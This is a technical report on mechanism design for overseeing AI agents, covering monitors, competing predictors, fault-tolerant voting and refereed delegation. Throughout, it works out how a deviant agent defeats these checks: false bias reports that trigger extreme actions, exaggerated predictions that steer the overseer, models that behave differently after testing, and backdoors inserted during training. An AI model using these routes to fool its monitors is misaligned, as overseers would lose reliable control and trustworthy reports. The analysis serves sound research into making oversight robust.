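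That version protects incentives. Another version also recovers the right answers with high probability, up to a renaming of the categories, when every question has a true answer and the agents' errors are otherwise independent. It tolerates a fraction of adversaries of at most 1/2,700, with the exact limit depending on how well the agents' evidence separates the possible answers. Neither version detects or punishes adversaries. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave that to future work.

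An overseer could reach these numbers cheaply by running a thousand copies of one model. Copies would have similar evidence and strategies, as the theorem requires. But if the model has a hidden goal, every copy probably has it too, so the share of adversaries would be close to 1. Using many different models makes it more plausible that only one agent is dishonest, but makes the assumption of identical relationships between agents harder to satisfy.

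## Rewards that set agents in competition

Schoenebeck and colleagues' scoring rules tolerate an adversary only when hundreds of other agents dilute its influence. Other designs need as few as two agents, because they give each agent a rival with different aims. In zero-sum debate, the rivals argue before a judge. In newer designs, they take actions, advise a user or make predictions. One related design uses a weak agent to steer a strong one.

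### Two agents with opposite biases

Suppose two AI agents each decide how many hours of security testing to give one of two similar programs. Both know the right number, $\theta$, and the overseer wants both to choose it. The first agent tends to order too much testing and the second too little. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, agent $i$ chooses a number $a_i$ and receives a payoff of $-(a_i-\theta-b_i)^2$, which is highest when it chooses $\theta+b_i$, where $b_i$ is its bias.

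The overseer knows neither bias, but it does know a decreasing curve that gives the second agent's bias for each possible bias of the first. Each agent's reward depends only on the gap between their actions, $D=a_2-a_1$. On the simplest curve, where the biases are equal and opposite, the formula gives both agents the same reward:

$$r=-\left(\frac1\eta-1\right)\frac{D^2}{2}$$

The designer chooses $\eta$. When it is below 1, the reward is a penalty for disagreement, and a smaller $\eta$ makes the penalty steeper.

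Bergemann and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the agents miss the right action by

$$-\frac{\eta}{2}(b_2-b_1)\quad\text{and}\quad+\frac{\eta}{2}(b_2-b_1)$$

With biases of 1 and −1 and $\eta=0.1$, the errors are 0.1 and −0.1. As $\eta$ approaches zero, so do the errors.

A penalty for disagreement would not normally have this effect, since two agents can agree on a wrong action. It works here because the agents are equally biased in opposite directions, so they agree on the right action. On other curves, penalizing disagreement is not enough. In equilibrium $D/\eta$ equals $b_2-b_1$, and only one pair of biases on the curve has that difference. The gap therefore determines both biases, and the reward formula uses it to correct each agent by the right amount.

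### When one agent ignores its reward

The following calculations are original and use the simplest curve. Suppose the second agent ignores its reward and misses the right action by $y$. With $k=(1/\eta-1)/2$, the first agent chooses its own error $x$ to maximise $-(x-b_1)^2-k(x-y)^2$, which gives

$$x=\frac{b_1+ky}{1+k}$$

The first agent's error is a weighted average of its own bias and the deviant's error. The weight on the deviant's error is $k/(1+k)$, or $(1-\eta)/(1+\eta)$, which tends to 1 as $\eta$ approaches 0. The table shows the effect when the first agent's bias is 1 and the deviant's error is 5.

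| $\eta$ | Size of each error in equilibrium | Weight on the deviant's error | First agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% | 4.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 4.92 |

The closer the design comes to the ideal in equilibrium, the more closely the other agent copies a deviant. In the public-project model, agents had reason to offset a lie with corrective misreports, but here they have a strong reason to copy it. At $\eta=0.1$, the first agent loses about 109 by keeping its equilibrium error of 0.1 and about 13 by following the deviant. The overseer's loss, the sum of the squared errors, is then 43, compared with 26 if it had not linked the rewards.

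A less extreme deviation does less damage. If the second agent ignores the reward and follows its bias of −1, the first agent's error is −0.64, and the overseer's loss is 1.4 instead of the 2 it would be without the penalty. An agent that ignores its reward and always takes the right action slightly increases its colleague's error, from 0.1 to 0.18, because the colleague's bias is no longer offset by an opposite one.

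An overseer can use the gap to detect a deviant with a large error, but it can miss one with a smaller error. If it knows that no bias exceeds 1 in size, then at $\eta=0.1$ the gap should never exceed 0.2 with obedient agents, so it would notice the gap of 0.73 produced by the deviant with an error of 5. But a deviant with an error of 2.1 draws the first agent to 1.9. The gap is then exactly 0.2, the same as for two obedient agents with biases of −1 and 1, who would be almost right.

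An agent that responds perfectly to its reward can cause the same errors if its bias is off the curve. Under this penalty, the two equilibrium errors always sum to $b_1+b_2$. If the second agent's bias is 3 instead of −1, the errors are again 1.9 and 2.1. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the design no longer reaches the ideal when biases can lie anywhere, and they leave open how to link rewards in that case.

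### A weak monitor that sets a stronger agent's rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also study a monitor that can't do the task itself. A stronger agent, the actor, observes the right action $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but prefers $\theta+b$. The monitor can't observe $\theta$ but can detect the bias $b$, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias $w$ and prefers $\theta+w$. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and $\theta$.

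The human can give the monitor different amounts of power. With the least, the monitor either approves the actor's action or imposes a fixed action of 1/2. With more, it chooses which actions the actor may take. With the most, it sets any reward schedule for the actor's actions, which lets it obtain exactly $\theta+w$, at a loss of $w^2$ to the human. Giving the monitor more power can reduce or increase the human's loss. When $w=0.1$ and the actor's bias is 0.3, the loss falls from 0.09 with simple approval to 0.063 with a choice of permitted actions and 0.01 with free choice of rewards. When the actor is unbiased, the loss is zero with simple approval but still 0.01 with free choice of rewards.

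A restricted menu of reward schedules removes this trade-off. The monitor reports the actor's bias as $\hat b$, and this report determines which schedule applies. For actions between 0 and 1, the schedule cancels a bias of $\hat b$, so the actor chooses $\theta$ after an honest report. The schedule also permits two extreme actions, $\bar a$ and $1-\bar a$, and forbids all others. If the monitor understates the bias by $\delta < 1$, the actor chooses $\theta+\delta$ when this is less than 1 and $\bar a$ otherwise. Overstating the bias triggers the other extreme action, $1-\bar a$.

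These extreme actions are there to deter the monitor from lying. Take $w=0.1$ and $\bar a=1.8$. By understating the actor's bias by 0.1, the monitor gets its favourite action 90% of the time and an action of 1.8 the other 10%. Its expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.056, so it prefers to be honest. The human does not need to know $w$, only a limit $\bar w$ on its size. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is the monitor's only best choice, and that the actor then chooses $\theta$, whenever

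$$\bar a>1+\bar w+\sqrt{\bar w^2+2\bar w}$$

The proof assumes that the monitor wants some action near the right one and dislikes actions far from it. A monitor that is broken or wants to cause harm has no such dislike, and the menu lets it trigger an extreme action. For example, suppose the actor's bias may be 0 or 0.3. If the monitor reports 0 when the bias is 0.3, the actor takes the action 1.8 in 30% of cases. The table compares the human's losses when the actor's bias is 0.3, and its last column was calculated for this report.

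| Monitor's power | Loss with a strategic monitor ($w=0.1$) | Largest loss a deviant monitor can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, or impose 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Choose the permitted actions | 0.063 | No limit |
| Choose any rewards | 0.01 | No limit |
| Choose from the menu ($\bar a=1.8$) | 0 | 0.34 |

The menu limits the damage, but a deviant monitor can still make the human almost four times worse off than if the actor had worked unsupervised. Allowing for more biased monitors raises that limit. With $\bar w=1$, $\bar a$ must exceed 3.73, and at 3.8 the human loses 2.7 from the same false report.

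An honest mistake by the monitor can also trigger the extreme actions. If actors can have any bias within some range and the monitor underestimates an actor's bias by 0.05, the actor takes the extreme action in 5% of cases and the human loses 0.036. The human would have lost 0.023 from the same mistake if the monitor had been free to set any rewards. The actor can also deviate by ignoring its rewards. The monitor's report then has no effect on what happens, so the monitor has no reason to report honestly.

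### Competing advisers

In both of these designs, the overseer sets the rewards. A user who consults AI models from several companies usually can't set the models' rewards, and possibly none of the models shares the user's aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies when competition between such models is enough to protect the user.

In one example, a doctor consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model aims to help patients but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies sponsor models, these preferences cancel out when the models' aims are averaged, leaving the doctor's own aim.

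The general condition is that some weighted average of the agents' payoffs comes close to the user's. Let $U_i(a,y)$ be agent $i$'s payoff when the user takes action $a$ and the true situation is $y$, and let $u(a,y)$ be the user's payoff. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. There must be weights $w_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every $a$ and $y$

$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

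Up to a constant shift, the user's payoff function lies within $\varepsilon$ of the convex hull of the agents' payoff functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Each agent first commits to a conversation rule, which sets its response to anything the user might say. This represents a company training and releasing a model. The user sees all the rules, talks to the agents and acts on what they reveal. Each agent's payoff depends only on what the user does, and it gains nothing from being chosen or believed.

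Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a single perfectly aligned agent. This holds if the user tests all the agents and then picks one to consult. It also holds if the user consults all of them, provided a perfectly aligned agent could teach the user the best action. Another theorem covers users who sometimes choose worse actions by mistake, but its bound has additional error terms, and it requires a condition on how the user's information overlaps with the agents'.

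In the proof, one agent hypothetically switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned agent would use. The user would then do at least as well as with an aligned agent, and the result would be the same whichever agent switched. In equilibrium, no agent gains by switching. The weighted sum of the agents' gains is approximately the user's gain, so the user can't gain much from the switch either.

### When a needed adviser stops competing

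The proof uses the best-response condition of every agent with a positive weight. Suppose agent $j$ behaves in some other way, while the others respond to it as well as they can. Let $G_j$ be the payoff that agent $j$ gives up by not switching to the aligned rule, or zero if it gives up nothing. Repeating the argument with this one condition missing, an original extension of the theorem, limits the user's loss to

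$$2\varepsilon+w_jG_j$$

An agent with no weight can therefore do anything without weakening the guarantee. Since $G_j$ is at most 1, a deviant among 20 equally weighted agents weakens it by at most 0.05. Few competitive designs limit the harm from one deviant in this way. The limit is less reassuring if the agents' private interests are much larger than the user's stake, because 0.05 on the agents' scale could be everything the user hoped to gain.

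An example by Collina and colleagues shows how much a user can lose with only two agents. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. One AI system acts as a prosecutor that always prefers a conviction, and another as a defence lawyer that always prefers an acquittal. The user wants the correct verdict, and the two agents' payoffs add up to the user's. In every equilibrium, the user learns the truth.

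If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the defence does best by calling every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant called innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and in the example the user acquits in a tie. The verdict is correct two thirds of the time, no better than if the user convicted everyone without asking either agent. Collina and colleagues use these strategies to show what happens when each agent ignores the other. The same strategies also describe a single deviant, the prosecutor, because the defence is already giving its best reply to a silent prosecutor, while the prosecutor could double the conviction rate from 1/3 to 2/3 by revealing the truth.

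With more agents, some equilibria withstand one agent's deviation. If two agents both reveal everything they know, neither can change the outcome alone. But this assumes the user has seen each agent's real conversation rule. A model that behaves differently after testing breaks that assumption, and the user may not notice.

An agent that leaves the market has a different effect, because the condition must then hold for the agents that remain. If one drug company withdraws its model, the average of the others is biased against its drug, and $\varepsilon$ rises. In Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, the condition only has to hold for some subset of the agents, so misaligned newcomers don't weaken the guarantee as long as that subset keeps competing. This result covers several users with different aims, and assumes that each agent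 can tailor its rule to each user. If every agent must use one rule for everybody, an equilibrium can exist in which no user learns anything, because each agent may care more about keeping one user ignorant than about informing another, and so prefer to tell neither.

### Evidence on competing advisers

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models can come close to a user's values. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt to represent the user's values and under 100 rewordings of it to represent the misaligned agents. In another, on films, each film's average human rating represented the user's values, and the model's ratings under 100 differently worded prompts represented the agents.

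With all 100 agents, the best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single agent on ethics and 75% less on films. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single agent, so the weights matter. The best combination gave a positive weight to only about 18 of the 100 agents on ethics and 26 on films, so most agents could have left without affecting it.

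These agents differed from the user only because of prompt wording, so their errors were more like noise than a hidden goal. The results are therefore only weak evidence that models with their own goals would have values that surround the user's in the same way.

Separate simulations computed equilibria for up to six agents in small games with three to five possible situations. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical limit and was often well above it. Adding a second agent usually improved the payoff greatly. Every simulated agent pursued its assigned payoff, so the simulations did not test an agent that departed from it.

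### Predictors that compete on accuracy

An overseer may want AI systems to predict the outcome of each available action, so that it can choose the action with the best predicted outcome. Scoring a single predictor on accuracy gives that predictor a reason to steer the overseer towards actions whose results are easy to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with two actions, here called A and B. A has a 50% chance of success and B has 25%, so the overseer prefers A. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the overseer takes A and the predictor scores −0.69 on average. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the overseer takes B and the predictor averages −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

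Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and reward each with its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. When all predictors are honest, each gets zero whichever action the overseer takes, so none gains from influencing the choice. The overseer takes the action with the most favourable prediction from any predictor. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the overseer takes the best action and all predictions about that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this zero-sum form has that effect.

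The theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In Hudson's experiments, neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions. A network trained without competition learned to steer the overseer's choice of action, and the overseer's benefit stopped growing. With competition, accuracy and the overseer's benefit both kept rising. Competition also removed most of the steering from networks that had already learned it. But a network always competed against a copy of itself or against a second prediction of its own, so the competing predictions never came from networks with different goals.

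### A predictor that doesn't care about its score

A deviant predictor can defeat the overseer's rule by exaggerating. If it gives B a 90% chance of success, the overseer takes B however many honest predictors give it lower odds, because the rule follows the most favourable prediction. The deviant isn't deterred by the terrible score it gets for exaggerating.

The deviant can also give the other predictor a reason to lie. A predictor is indifferent between actions only while its rivals are equally accurate about all of them. Once a deviant predicts one action's outcome very inaccurately, the other predictor gains if the overseer takes that action. The table gives original calculations for two predictors, where the deviant predicts honestly about action A and falsely about action B. The second and third rules are alternatives that Hudson also proves work in equilibrium with two predictors.

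| Overseer's rule | Deviant's prediction for B | Action if the other is honest | Other's score if honest | Other's score from a profitable lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most favourable prediction | 90% | B | 1.19 | None available |
| Follow the most favourable prediction | 1% | A | 0 | 0.46, by predicting 51% for B |
| Average the predictions | 70% | A | 0 | 0.42, by predicting 31% for B |
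| Follow a predictor chosen at random | 90% | A or B, equally often | 0.60 | 1.05, by predicting 51% for B |

In the first row, honesty remains the other predictor's best choice, but the overseer still takes the wrong action. In the second, the other predictor can exaggerate B's chances just enough for the overseer to take B, and then win on accuracy because its prediction is less wrong than the deviant's. If it had stayed honest, the deviant's claim about B would have been harmless. In the third, the other predictor gains by adding a small lie that lets the deviant's larger one succeed, whereas averaging would have protected the overseer if the other predictor had been honest.

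Hudson notes the possibility behind the second row and treats it as an advantage. Strategic predictors avoid wild claims about actions nobody is going to take, because such claims expose them to a loss. A predictor that ignores its score lacks that deterrent, and the overseer ends up with the worse action.

A stricter rule makes honesty about every action strictly optimal in equilibrium. If the predictors disagree about any action, the overseer takes one they disagree about. Otherwise, it takes the action they all predict to be best. Hudson warns that slight errors by the predictors would make the choice arbitrary. A dishonest predictor could also get the overseer to take any available action, however harmful, by misstating the consequences of that action alone. To prevent this, the overseer would have to remove every unacceptable action before asking for predictions, without relying on the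 predictors to identify them.

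## Mechanisms built to tolerate faulty agents

The honesty proofs for competitive rewards, like most of the earlier ones, apply only when every agent responds to the rewards. Computer scientists who design networks, by contrast, expect a few machines to fail in unpredictable ways and build protocols that work anyway. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) brought this approach to mechanism design.

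### Equilibria that survive a faulty agent

Eliaz's theory assumes that at most $k$ of $n$ agents are faulty. The non-faulty agents know this limit, but neither they nor the designer knows who is faulty or what a faulty agent will do. The theory covers deliberate deviation as well as mistakes.

Let $a^*$ be the list of actions that the designer recommends. For agent $i$, let $M$ be any set of at most $k$ other agents, $a_M$ anything those agents might do, and $a^*_R$ the recommended actions of everyone else. The list $a^*$ is a $k$-fault-tolerant equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

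$$u_i(a_i^*,a_R^*,a_M)\;\ge\;u_i(a_i,a_R^*,a_M)\quad\text{for every }M\text{ and every }a_M$$

When $k=0$, the set $M$ is empty and the condition describes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When $k=n-1$, $M$ can include every other agent, so each agent's action must be a dominant strategy. Tolerating one deviant is a condition between these two in strength, unless the mechanism has only two agents, in which case it requires dominant strategies.

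Many ordinary equilibria fail at $k=1$. In the public project, one agent's false report gave all the others a reason to misreport. *α-robust equilibrium in anonymous games* (Vasal and Berry, 2020) connects this kind of fragility to Ehud Kalai's defection index, the smallest number of defectors that makes the remaining agents want to change their actions. The honest equilibrium of the public project has an index of 1, the lowest possible.

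Eliaz requires outcome robustness as well as incentive robustness, because good incentives don't protect the outcome. In a second-price auction, honesty is a dominant strategy, so it remains a bidder's best strategy however many other bidders are faulty. But one faulty bidder who bids too high still takes the item from the bidder who values it most. In fault-tolerant implementation, the outcome must also be one the designer wants whenever at least $n-k$ agents follow the equilibrium.

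### Ignoring a lone dissenter

Eliaz gives a general mechanism that meets both requirements if there are at least three agents and

$$k<\frac n2-1$$

The inequality means that the faulty agents plus one more agent would still be a minority, so tolerating one faulty agent requires at least five agents.

The mechanism relies on a strong assumption, which is that the agents all know one another's preferences and only the designer doesn't. As an illustration, suppose five AI reviewers all know whether a program is safe, and each knows what the others want in either case. The overseer wants to ship the program if it is safe and hold it otherwise. Each reviewer submits a verdict (safe or unsafe), a decision (ship or hold) and a whole number. With $k=1$, the overseer applies these rules:

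1. If at least four reviewers submit the same verdict and the decision that goes with it, the overseer carries out that decision. A lone dissenter has no effect.
2. If exactly three agree in this way, the overseer still follows them, with one exception. If the other two agree on a different verdict and decision, and neither of them would prefer that decision if the majority's verdict were true, the overseer follows those two.
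3. In all other cases, the reviewer who submitted the highest number chooses the decision.

The second rule lets a minority expose a lying majority. At least one of two dissenters must be non-faulty. The dissenters are also believable, because they would gain nothing by changing the decision if the majority were telling the truth. With only four reviewers, the vote could split two against two, and the overseer couldn't tell which pair to treat as the majority.

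The third rule is meant to prevent bad equilibria, since a reviewer who dislikes the result can always submit a higher number. Few overseers would want to run such a contest, but Eliaz also gives more natural mechanisms for particular problems, such as trading goods or giving a prize to the person who values it most.

### Which decisions the mechanism can implement

The designer's aim must satisfy two conditions. The first, no veto power, requires that any outcome that at least $n-1$ agents rank at the top be acceptable to the designer. The second, $k$-monotonicity, applies when an outcome is right in one situation and wrong in another. It requires an alternative that at least $k+1$ agents like no better than this outcome in the first situation, and that at least one of them strictly prefers in the second. This condition ensures that a large enough group can credibly object to a false majority.

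Reviewers who want what the overseer wants satisfy both conditions. But suppose four of the five always want to ship, and only reviewer 5 wants to hold an unsafe program. The no-veto condition fails because it would require the overseer to accept shipping that program. Monotonicity fails too, because only one reviewer prefers holding an unsafe program to shipping it, and the condition requires two. Eliaz proves that monotonicity is necessary for a rule like this one, which picks a single outcome in each situation, so no mechanism can tolerate a faulty reviewer here. Without faults, the overseer could let reviewer 5 decide, but that fails if reviewer 5 is faulty.

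Rewards can make this example work if the overseer can fine any reviewer and pay a bonus to one reviewer at a time. Each reviewer then wants the bonus for itself, so no outcome is the favourite of four reviewers and the no-veto condition never applies. A large enough fine on reviewer 1 for shipping also makes reviewer 1 prefer holding an unsafe program, which provides the second reviewer that monotonicity requires. Both the example and this calculation are original. Ziad (2009) shows that weaker versions of the no-veto condition are enough when combined with other requirements.

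Eliaz's mechanism still has a serious weakness. Suppose all five reviewers report that an unsafe program is safe. No reviewer can change the decision alone, so this is an ordinary equilibrium, though not a fault-tolerant one. Eliaz argues that it is unstable because a reviewer who expects a faulty colleague to dissent in the right way would want to dissent too. But a reviewer who expects no such dissent has no reason to do so, and Eliaz acknowledges that his argument depends on considering some beliefs more reasonable than others.

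Fault tolerance can protect a false consensus. Vasal and Berry describe a game in which players choose one of three actions and earn 1 point for matching the most common choice. Agreement on any of the three remains stable even when almost half the players behave arbitrarily. If one action were the truthful answer, agreement on either of the other two would be just as stable.

The mechanism can ignore a lone dissenter only because every agent knows everything relevant. In the earlier example, only one of the two reviewers found the hidden flaw, so a rule that ignored lone dissenters would have discarded the only correct warning. To use Eliaz's approach, an overseer would have to pay several reviewers to inspect the same part of the program thoroughly enough that all the competent ones find the flaw.

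### Protecting the other agents from harm

Another agent's lie can hurt an honest agent that has no reason to lie itself. In the earlier median example, when the reviewer who believed 4 reported 10, the reviewer who believed 5 got a worse result and couldn't have done better by lying.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced a stricter equilibrium in 2006 that rules this out. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, define it in two parts:

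- **$k$-resilience:** no group of up to $k$ agents can all gain by deviating together, even if they share what they know.
- **$t$-immunity:** nothing that up to $t$ arbitrary agents do can lower the payoffs of the rest.

An equilibrium is $(k,t)$-robust if it is $t$-immune and the group of $k$ can't gain even with help from the $t$ arbitrary agents. A $(1,0)$-robust equilibrium is an ordinary one. Abraham and colleagues point out that Eliaz's definition has no counterpart to immunity.

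The median rule is not 1-immune, even though honesty is dominant. An overseer might accept that, since it cares more about getting the right score than about what the reviewers want. Immunity matters more if the agents belong to different companies, which could withdraw their agents when another company's faulty model keeps reducing their reward.

Besides raising $k$, a designer can protect against collusion by giving agents a reason to betray fellow defectors. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, give an example with three pirates and 300 coins. If all of them cooperate, each gets 100. If two defect together, they get 150 each and the third gets nothing. The designer adds an option to betray a fellow defector and take all 300 coins, so neither can safely defect with the other. In the simplest version of their general construction, an agent can report others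 for deviating, and a false report lowers only the payoff of the agent that makes it. But the designer has to see who deviated, and the prospect of betrayal deters only agents that care about their payoffs, so it does not deter a faulty one.

### Replacing a trusted mediator with messages

Some mechanisms need a mediator, a trusted party that collects private reports and sends each agent a recommendation. Abraham and colleagues ask when agents can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. The table gives their thresholds and the smallest number of agents that meets each one. "Approximate" means that an agent may still gain by deviating, but the designer can make that gain as small as desired.

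| What the agents have | Threshold | Agents for $k=1$, $t=0$ | Agents for $k=t=1$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | $n>3k+3t$ | 4 | 7 | Exact |
| A punishment as well | $n>2k+3t$ | 3 | 6 | Exact |
| A broadcast channel | $n>2k+2t$ | 3 | 5 | Approximate |
| Cryptography | $n>k+3t$ | 2 | 5 | Approximate |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | $n>k+t$ | 2 | 3 | Approximate |

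A punishment is a set of strategies that leaves every agent worse off than in equilibrium, even if $k+t$ agents refuse to take part. A broadcast channel sends everyone the same message. A directory of public keys lets agents check who signed a message, so a faulty agent cannot forge statements by others.

Punishment works only if the other agents still have time to carry it out. Suppose three agents each hold part of a secret. An agent gets 1 if all three learn the secret, 2 if it learns the secret and another agent doesn't, and −3 if it fails to learn it. If the exchange has a fixed maximum length, at some point an agent can withhold its message and learn the secret while another agent doesn't, and it is then too late for the others to respond effectively. Abraham and colleagues prove that no protocol with a fixed maximum length works for every three-agent game of this kind. A protocol of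 random length can work, and it needs only a constant number of rounds on average.

Below these thresholds, some games have no solution, but a particular game may still have one. The protocols only replace the mediator, so the mechanism must already be $(k,t)$-robust with a mediator. They can't repair a mechanism in which a single lie gives other agents a reason to lie. An overseer that can run the mechanism on its own trusted computer doesn't need the protocols.

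### Byzantine agreement

The requirement for more than three times as many agents as faults comes from an older problem in computer science called Byzantine agreement. A group of machines must settle on one value even though some may behave arbitrarily, for example by telling different machines different things. Geffner and Tennenholtz cite protocols that achieve this with $n$ machines, $t$ of them faulty, whenever $n>3t$. Tolerating one faulty machine therefore requires at least four machines in total.

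A simple version with four machines shows why. One machine, the sender, sends a value to the other three, and each of these receivers forwards what it got to the other two. Each receiver then has three values and takes the majority. If the sender is honest and one receiver lies, each honest receiver has at least two correct values. If the sender lies, all three receivers are honest, so they get the same three values and reach the same decision.

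With only one sender and two receivers, this doesn't work. A receiver that hears "ship" from the sender and "the sender told me to hold" from the other receiver cannot tell which of them lied.

These protocols assume that non-faulty machines will follow instructions. Eliaz calls this the main difference between the two fields, since engineers program processors, while a mechanism designer has to give people a reason to comply. AI models fall between these cases because developers train them to follow instructions, but training doesn't ensure obedience the way a simple program does.

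*Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) studies agreement when the non-faulty agents have preferences. A group of $n$ agents must agree on 0 or 1. They all want to reach agreement, but each would rather agree on its own value. The protocol must be fair, meaning that each agent's preferred value has at least a $1/n$ chance of winning. Even if the only possible fault is that one agent crashes and stops sending messages, no fair protocol gives agents a reason to comply in every case.

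In the proof, one agent prefers 1 and all the others prefer 0. If that agent crashes before sending anything, nobody else can learn its preference and the group must choose 0. If it crashes very late, the group sometimes chooses 1. Somewhere between these cases, a single message makes a choice of 1 possible. The agent that receives it prefers 0 and gains by pretending that the message never arrived. The group still agrees, so the protocol has tolerated the deviation in the usual sense, but the agent has biased the decision by faking a fault.

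Halpern and Vilaça recover an equilibrium by no longer requiring it to hold for every possible pattern of crashes. If crashes follow a suitable probability distribution and at least two agents are guaranteed not to crash, agents do best on average by complying. The protocol deters pretence by having agents abandon the agreement if they notice an inconsistency, an outcome everyone dislikes.

Computer scientists also use the BAR model, which includes Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol even when it is against their interests, and rational ones follow it only if they benefit. A panel of AI agents could contain all three. An agent may look altruistic in tests but turn out to be rational when the stakes rise, which makes oversight harder.

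### Finding a lie with one honest server

Byzantine agreement and Eliaz's mechanism both require most of the agents to be non-faulty. A single honest agent is enough when the overseer can check one small part of the work. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client with a weak computer sends a long calculation to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

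Suppose two servers each run a program of a million steps and report different results. They agree on the starting state and the rules for each step. A referee, who may be the client, settles the dispute as follows:

1. The referee asks both servers for the state of the program halfway through.
2. If their answers differ, the servers diverged in the first half. If their answers match, they diverged in the second half.
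3. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until only one step remains.
4. The referee runs that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

Because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds are enough. The prime-counting debate used the same idea to trace a false total to a single number. A dishonest server can lie about any intermediate state, but this only changes where the referee finds the error. In practice, the servers send short fingerprints (hashes) of each state, so the referee doesn't have to read the program's whole memory.

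The referee needs little computing power, but it has to know the exact rule for every step, and two honest servers must always get identical results. Judging whether code is dangerous doesn't divide into steps like these. The method also doesn't help when every server gives the same wrong answer, because the referee then sees no dispute.

### Refereed delegation for language models

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running language models. A provider that a company hires to train a model could cheat by stopping the training early or inserting a backdoor. In Verde, the company gives the same job to two or more providers and needs only one of them to be honest.

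When two providers disagree, the referee first finds the training step at which their models diverged. It then finds the first operation in that step on which they disagree, such as a matrix multiplication, and runs only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The providers save checkpoints at intervals and rerun only the disputed stretches. If they save 20 checkpoints at each level of detail, they repeat less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute.

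Honest providers can disagree because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. It slowed the training and use of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by around 60% on one type of chip. Even with two providers each doing all the work, the total computation was less than ten times that of an ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs of the same work require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself.

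Verde protects against a dishonest provider but not against a dishonest model. If a model has learned to hide bugs, two honest providers running it will return the same misleading review. An overseer could still use Verde to make sure that a provider is running the model the overseer tested.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closer to judging the quality of a model's answers. An overseer must choose the more accurate of two models but can't see how they work. Finding the true answer to even one question may require an expensive experiment, such as making a protein and imaging it. Two AI systems, called provers, help with the comparison, and at least one of them is honest.

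In the simplest version, the overseer draws a random sample of questions and asks both provers for each model's answer and the true answer. If the provers disagree anywhere, the overseer checks one disputed value and then uses the report of the prover that was right. The overseer therefore needs only one check instead of the whole series of experiments. Estimating the models' error rates to within $\eta$ requires a sample size proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

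A harder version guarantees that the chosen model's error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model, except with a small chance of failure. If two models differ on only a few of a vast number of possible questions, a random sample will probably miss those few. So Canetti and colleagues have the provers supply random examples on which the models differ, and use a halving procedure to catch a prover that chooses the examples unfairly. The overseer still checks only one true answer.

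The provers may have to do an enormous amount of work. Questions described by 50 yes-or-no features have about $10^{15}$ possible forms, and if the models differ on only two, a prover with no other knowledge may have to try a large share of the forms. Canetti and colleagues prove that some exponential work is unavoidable in general, though provers can be fast when they know that each model depends on only a few features.

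An honest prover's mistakes are also a problem. Suppose the honest prover gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, while the dishonest prover knows all the answers and falsifies 10 others. If the overseer checks one of the 20 disputed values at random, it has a 50% chance of catching the honest prover's mistake and adopting the dishonest prover's whole report. If the dishonest prover falsifies 90 answers instead, the chance falls to 10%, so the method protects best against provers that falsify many answers. This calculation is original to this report. An overseer could reduce the risk by checking several disputed values.

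Canetti and colleagues write that such protocols often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are strategic and have opposing goals. As evidence, they cite a refereed delegation protocol in commercial use, where rewards give competing participants a reason to be truthful. Their theorems, however, assume that one prover follows the protocol.

### The cost of false disputes

A deviant that is sure to lose can still dispute a correct result and force the referee and the honest server through all 20 rounds. If the referee excludes a server after its first proven lie, one deviant can do this only once, unless it can return under new names.

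Blockchain designers have studied this problem closely, because some blockchains (shared public ledgers) use refereed delegation to settle disputes about transactions processed elsewhere, and anyone can make a claim. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes the tradeoffs. If the referee resolves disputes one after another, false claims can delay the result indefinitely. If it resolves them all at once, the honest party may run out of money or computing power. If it limits who can take part, it may exclude the only honest party.

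An attacker can also delay the result by using agents that support the right answer. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack on an earlier system in which each party took part in one dispute at a time. One of the attacker's $N$ agents makes a false claim, and the others back the correct claim. The false claimant challenges the attacker's other agents first, and each of them loses on purpose as slowly as possible. This delays the result by about $2N$ challenge periods, or roughly 20 weeks with ten agents and periods of about a week.

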